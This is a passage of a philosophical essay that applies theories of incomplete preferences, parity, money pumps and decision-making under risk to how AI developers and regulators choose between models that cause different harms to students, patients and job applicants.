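If the developer has to release one model for everything, it can rule out C and D without any weights, because A dominates C and B dominates D. On Sen's standard it may then release either A or B, so it doesn't need a total. If it releases B, it can truthfully tell a patient whose care was delayed that no available model was better, but not that the reasons for B were stronger than the reasons for A. Boot thinks such decisions may be hard to justify completely and impartially without determinate weights. Raz's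 appeal to the will is also less satisfying here than in a choice of career, because the patient had no part in the developer's choice.

A regulator has to decide how much attention each sector gets. Suppose people disagree about how many students learning less would be as bad as one delay in care, but all their answers are between 100 and 200. If moving one inspector from schools to clinics would prevent two delays a year but 100 more students would learn less, that is 50 students per delay, so everyone would support the move. If 300 more students would learn less, that is 150 per delay, so some would support the move and others would oppose it. The regulator can keep moving inspectors until people no longer all agree. It therefore needs a rough range for how people compare the two harms and an estimate of what inspectors achieve, but not a total harm score for every model.

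Sen thinks partial agreement of this kind is enough for many public decisions. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to abolish slavery, although Sen imagines that Smith would have given markets a larger role afterwards than Wollstonecraft would. Their agreement did not settle how large that role should be. Similarly, a regulator with 20 inspectors has to assign all of them, even if partial agreement only settles where some should go.

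### Replacements that end with a worse model

Under Sen's standard, several decisions can each be justified even though together they leave people worse off. Suppose the city that uses its model equally in each context now has model A. It replaces A with B, and a year later replaces B with a new model, E. The totals use the officials' weights of 100 and 200 for a delay in care.

| Model | Education | Health | Employment | Total at 100 | Total at 200 |
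|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 2 | 20 | 700 | 900 |
| B | 100 | 3 | 25 | 650 | 950 |
| E | 310 | 2 | 21 | 720 | 920 |

B is better than both A and E at a weight of 100 and worse than both at 200. The officials could therefore defend each replacement by saying that the new model was not worse than the old one. But A dominates E, so the city has ended up with a model that harms ten more students and one more applicant than A, with no offsetting benefit.

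If the supplier now offers to restore A for $1,000, the officials have a good reason to pay, because A is better than E at every weight. They would then have spent $1,000 to get back the model they started with, and the cycle could repeat. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes this kind of argument, in which someone who knows in advance what choices they will face still pays for something they could have kept for free. Critics conclude that leaving options unranked is irrational. Parity alone doesn't solve the problem. *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007) argues that anyone who may choose either of two options on a par can be exploited in the same way.

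The argument is weaker than a similar one against people with cyclic preferences, who prefer B to A, E to B and A to E. Those people would want to make every exchange, whereas the city was permitted but not required to make the first two. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also note that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

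Nien-hê Hsieh replies that constant switching can defeat the purpose of choosing. A career succeeds only if someone stays in it, and a person who has chosen music may come to value it more. This reply applies well to a school whose teachers need a year to learn how to use a new tutor, but less well if the city can replace a model by changing a setting that nobody notices.

Broome holds that when we choose one career over another, we also decide against worse versions of the career we rejected. On this view, when the officials gave up A for B, they also decided against anything worse than A, including E. They may change their minds, but then they can no longer endorse the first replacement. According to Broome, someone who endorses both decisions at once is "in a puzzling condition". The officials' own weights support him, since at every weight from 100 to 200 at least one of the replacements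 increased the total harm.

Chang replies that by committing ourselves to one of two options on a par, we create a new reason to stay with it. Elson doubts that we can create reasons just by willing them. A promise to pay someone £10 creates a reason by changing the facts. The city can do the same by promising teachers and clinics that it will keep B for two years. They will make plans that depend on B, which gives the officials an ordinary reason not to switch, whether or not Chang is right that commitment alone can create one.

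Elson also questions Chang's argument that we create reasons when we keep deliberating about a hard choice. Elson went on comparing travel insurance policies after finding one that seemed best, partly to be surer of not making a costly mistake. Officials who keep arguing about A and B may likewise be checking their figures.

Broome's reply suggests that before each replacement, the officials could compare the new model with every model they have given up and reject it if an earlier one was better. Under this rule, they would have rejected E without having to agree on a weight. The rule needs an exception when circumstances change, for example if A is no longer available or residents start asking far more health questions.

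### Releasing a model without knowing how people will use it

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) discusses people who have no preference between two things, even after a small improvement to one of them. He asks what they should do when they don't know which they will get. Doody, in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, presents Hare's case using a ski holiday and a beach holiday that you can't rank, even with a dollar added to one. A fair coin determines which holiday voucher goes in which of two closed boxes. Someone then adds a dollar to the larger box.

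| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Ski holiday and $1 | Beach holiday and $1 |
| Regular box | Beach holiday | Ski holiday |

Hare leans towards the view that you must take the box with the dollar, because it offers the same chance of each holiday, plus a dollar. The argument against this view is that, whichever way the coin landed, you would not prefer the contents of that box if you could see inside both.

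A developer can face the same problem. Suppose a college will use the developer's model to tutor students and to screen applicants for paid placements, either entirely in English or entirely in Spanish. At release, the developer thinks the two languages are equally likely. Version P makes tutoring mistakes in English and screening mistakes in Spanish, and version Q does the reverse. Suppose too that a setback in algebra and time in a worse job are unranked relative to each other, whether each lasts 11 or 12 weeks.

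| | The college uses English | The college uses Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Version P | A student falls 11 weeks behind | A rejected applicant spends 11 weeks in a worse job |
| Version Q | A rejected applicant spends 12 weeks in a worse job | A student falls 12 weeks behind |

Hare's theory, prospectism, favours P. It considers every complete ranking that fits the judgements the developer already makes, and permits an option only if it has the best expected value on at least one of them. Let S₁₁ and S₁₂ be the badness of the two setbacks, and J₁₁ and J₁₂ the badness of the two periods in a worse job. The expected harm is

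P = ½S₁₁ + ½J₁₁

Q = ½S₁₂ + ½J₁₂.

Since 11 weeks of either harm is less bad than 12, P is lower whatever the other numbers are.

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield hold that we may always choose an option if, however things turn out, its result isn't worse than any alternative's. On their view, the developer may release either version, because neither P's harm nor Q's is worse than the other in English or in Spanish.

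They also deny that we can count the extra dollar as a separate reason. In their example, a charity offers a man who has lost his clothes in a fire one of two boxes. A coin toss decided which box got a voucher for a suit shop and which got a voucher for casual clothes. The right box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the charity put the casual voucher in the left box and added a suit to both boxes. The man wants a suit together with casual clothes far more than anything else, and only the left box might contain both. Yet counting the items one by one would favor the right box, because the boxes offer equal chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has a dollar. The example shows that combinations matter, but it gives the developer no reason to choose Q, since neither version combines harms in a special way.

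Francis and Gustafsson defend the choice of P by pointing out that we should not always adopt the attitude we would have with full information. If one bet pays on heads and an otherwise identical bet pays on tails, we know that we will prefer one of them once we see the coin, but we should be indifferent until then.

Their main argument is easier to follow with a version R, which causes a 12-week setback in English and 12 weeks in a worse job in Spanish. P is better than R in both languages. R differs from Q only in which language goes with which harm, which should not matter if the languages are equally likely. So P is better than Q. Bales and colleagues would have to deny that R and Q are equally good, which seems hard because both offer the same chances of the same harms. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* adds that any plausible theory that never requires us to prefer P in such cases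 will violate transitivity.

The case for P is even stronger if many colleges use the model. If 500 use it in English and 500 in Spanish, and one person is harmed at each college, P sets 500 students back 11 weeks and leaves 500 applicants in worse jobs for 11 weeks. Under Q, each harm lasts 12 weeks. P is then better on each kind of harm, so the developer no longer needs a theory of risk to choose it.

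This result depends on the odds. Bales and colleagues replace the coin in Hare's case with a die, and prospectism then permits either box. Similarly, if the developer thought there was a five-in-six chance that the college would use English, P would probably harm a student and Q would probably harm an applicant. Someone who thinks the setback is worse could then reasonably choose Q. The argument for P is therefore little help to a developer that has no idea how likely each use is.

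Average figures can also mislead. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) imagines that Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks, is offered a coin flip. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, but she prefers neither exchange to what she has now. Lederman at first finds it strange that she should prefer the coin flip to keeping what she has, but then shows that standard principles about risk imply that she should. A developer faces a similar puzzle if an update helps patients at the expense of students in one setting and does the reverse in another. On average, the update may reduce every kind of harm, even if it doesn't do so in any single school or clinic.

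### Rules that avoid a total

Developers and public bodies can make many decisions without adding harms together. The least controversial rule is to remove dominated models, but a very bad model can escape removal because of a trivial advantage. If D set back 99 students instead of 100, B would no longer dominate it, even though D would still delay care for 27 more patients. The officials could reject D by agreeing that delaying one patient's care is at least as bad as setting back one student, but that would be a judgement about weights, though a very weak one.

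They could also set a limit for each harm. With limits of 250 students, five patients and 30 applicants, B passes and A fails. With limits of 350, two and 20, A passes and B fails. Whoever sets the limits can therefore decide between A and B without stating a rate of exchange. The result also doesn't depend on how far a model is above or below a limit. Under the first set of limits, a model that harmed 251 students and nobody else would fail, and the developer of a model that passed would have no reason to improve it.

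These objections are weaker when the officials can defend each limit on its own. A hospital might refuse any model that delays care more often than its current telephone line, and a job centre might refuse any that discriminates by sex. Neither has to know how the harms compare. But if no model meets every limit, the officials still have to compare harms to decide which limit to relax.

Publishing the whole profile lets the school check the education column and the hospital check the health column. The developer still needs a way to decide which model to release, and a buyer that uses one model for everything may weigh the columns in private or count the columns in which each model does best.

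The officials can also record their reasons. Suppose they choose B over A because sparing 200 students matters more than one delay and five wrongful rejections. This implies that one delay matters less than sparing 200 students. If a year later they refuse a model that would spare 250 students because it would delay care for one more patient, they contradict their earlier reasoning, and anyone who reads both records can ask which decision they still defend. If they found no reason to prefer B to A, they should record that instead, so that nobody later mistakes the choice for a finding that B does less harm.
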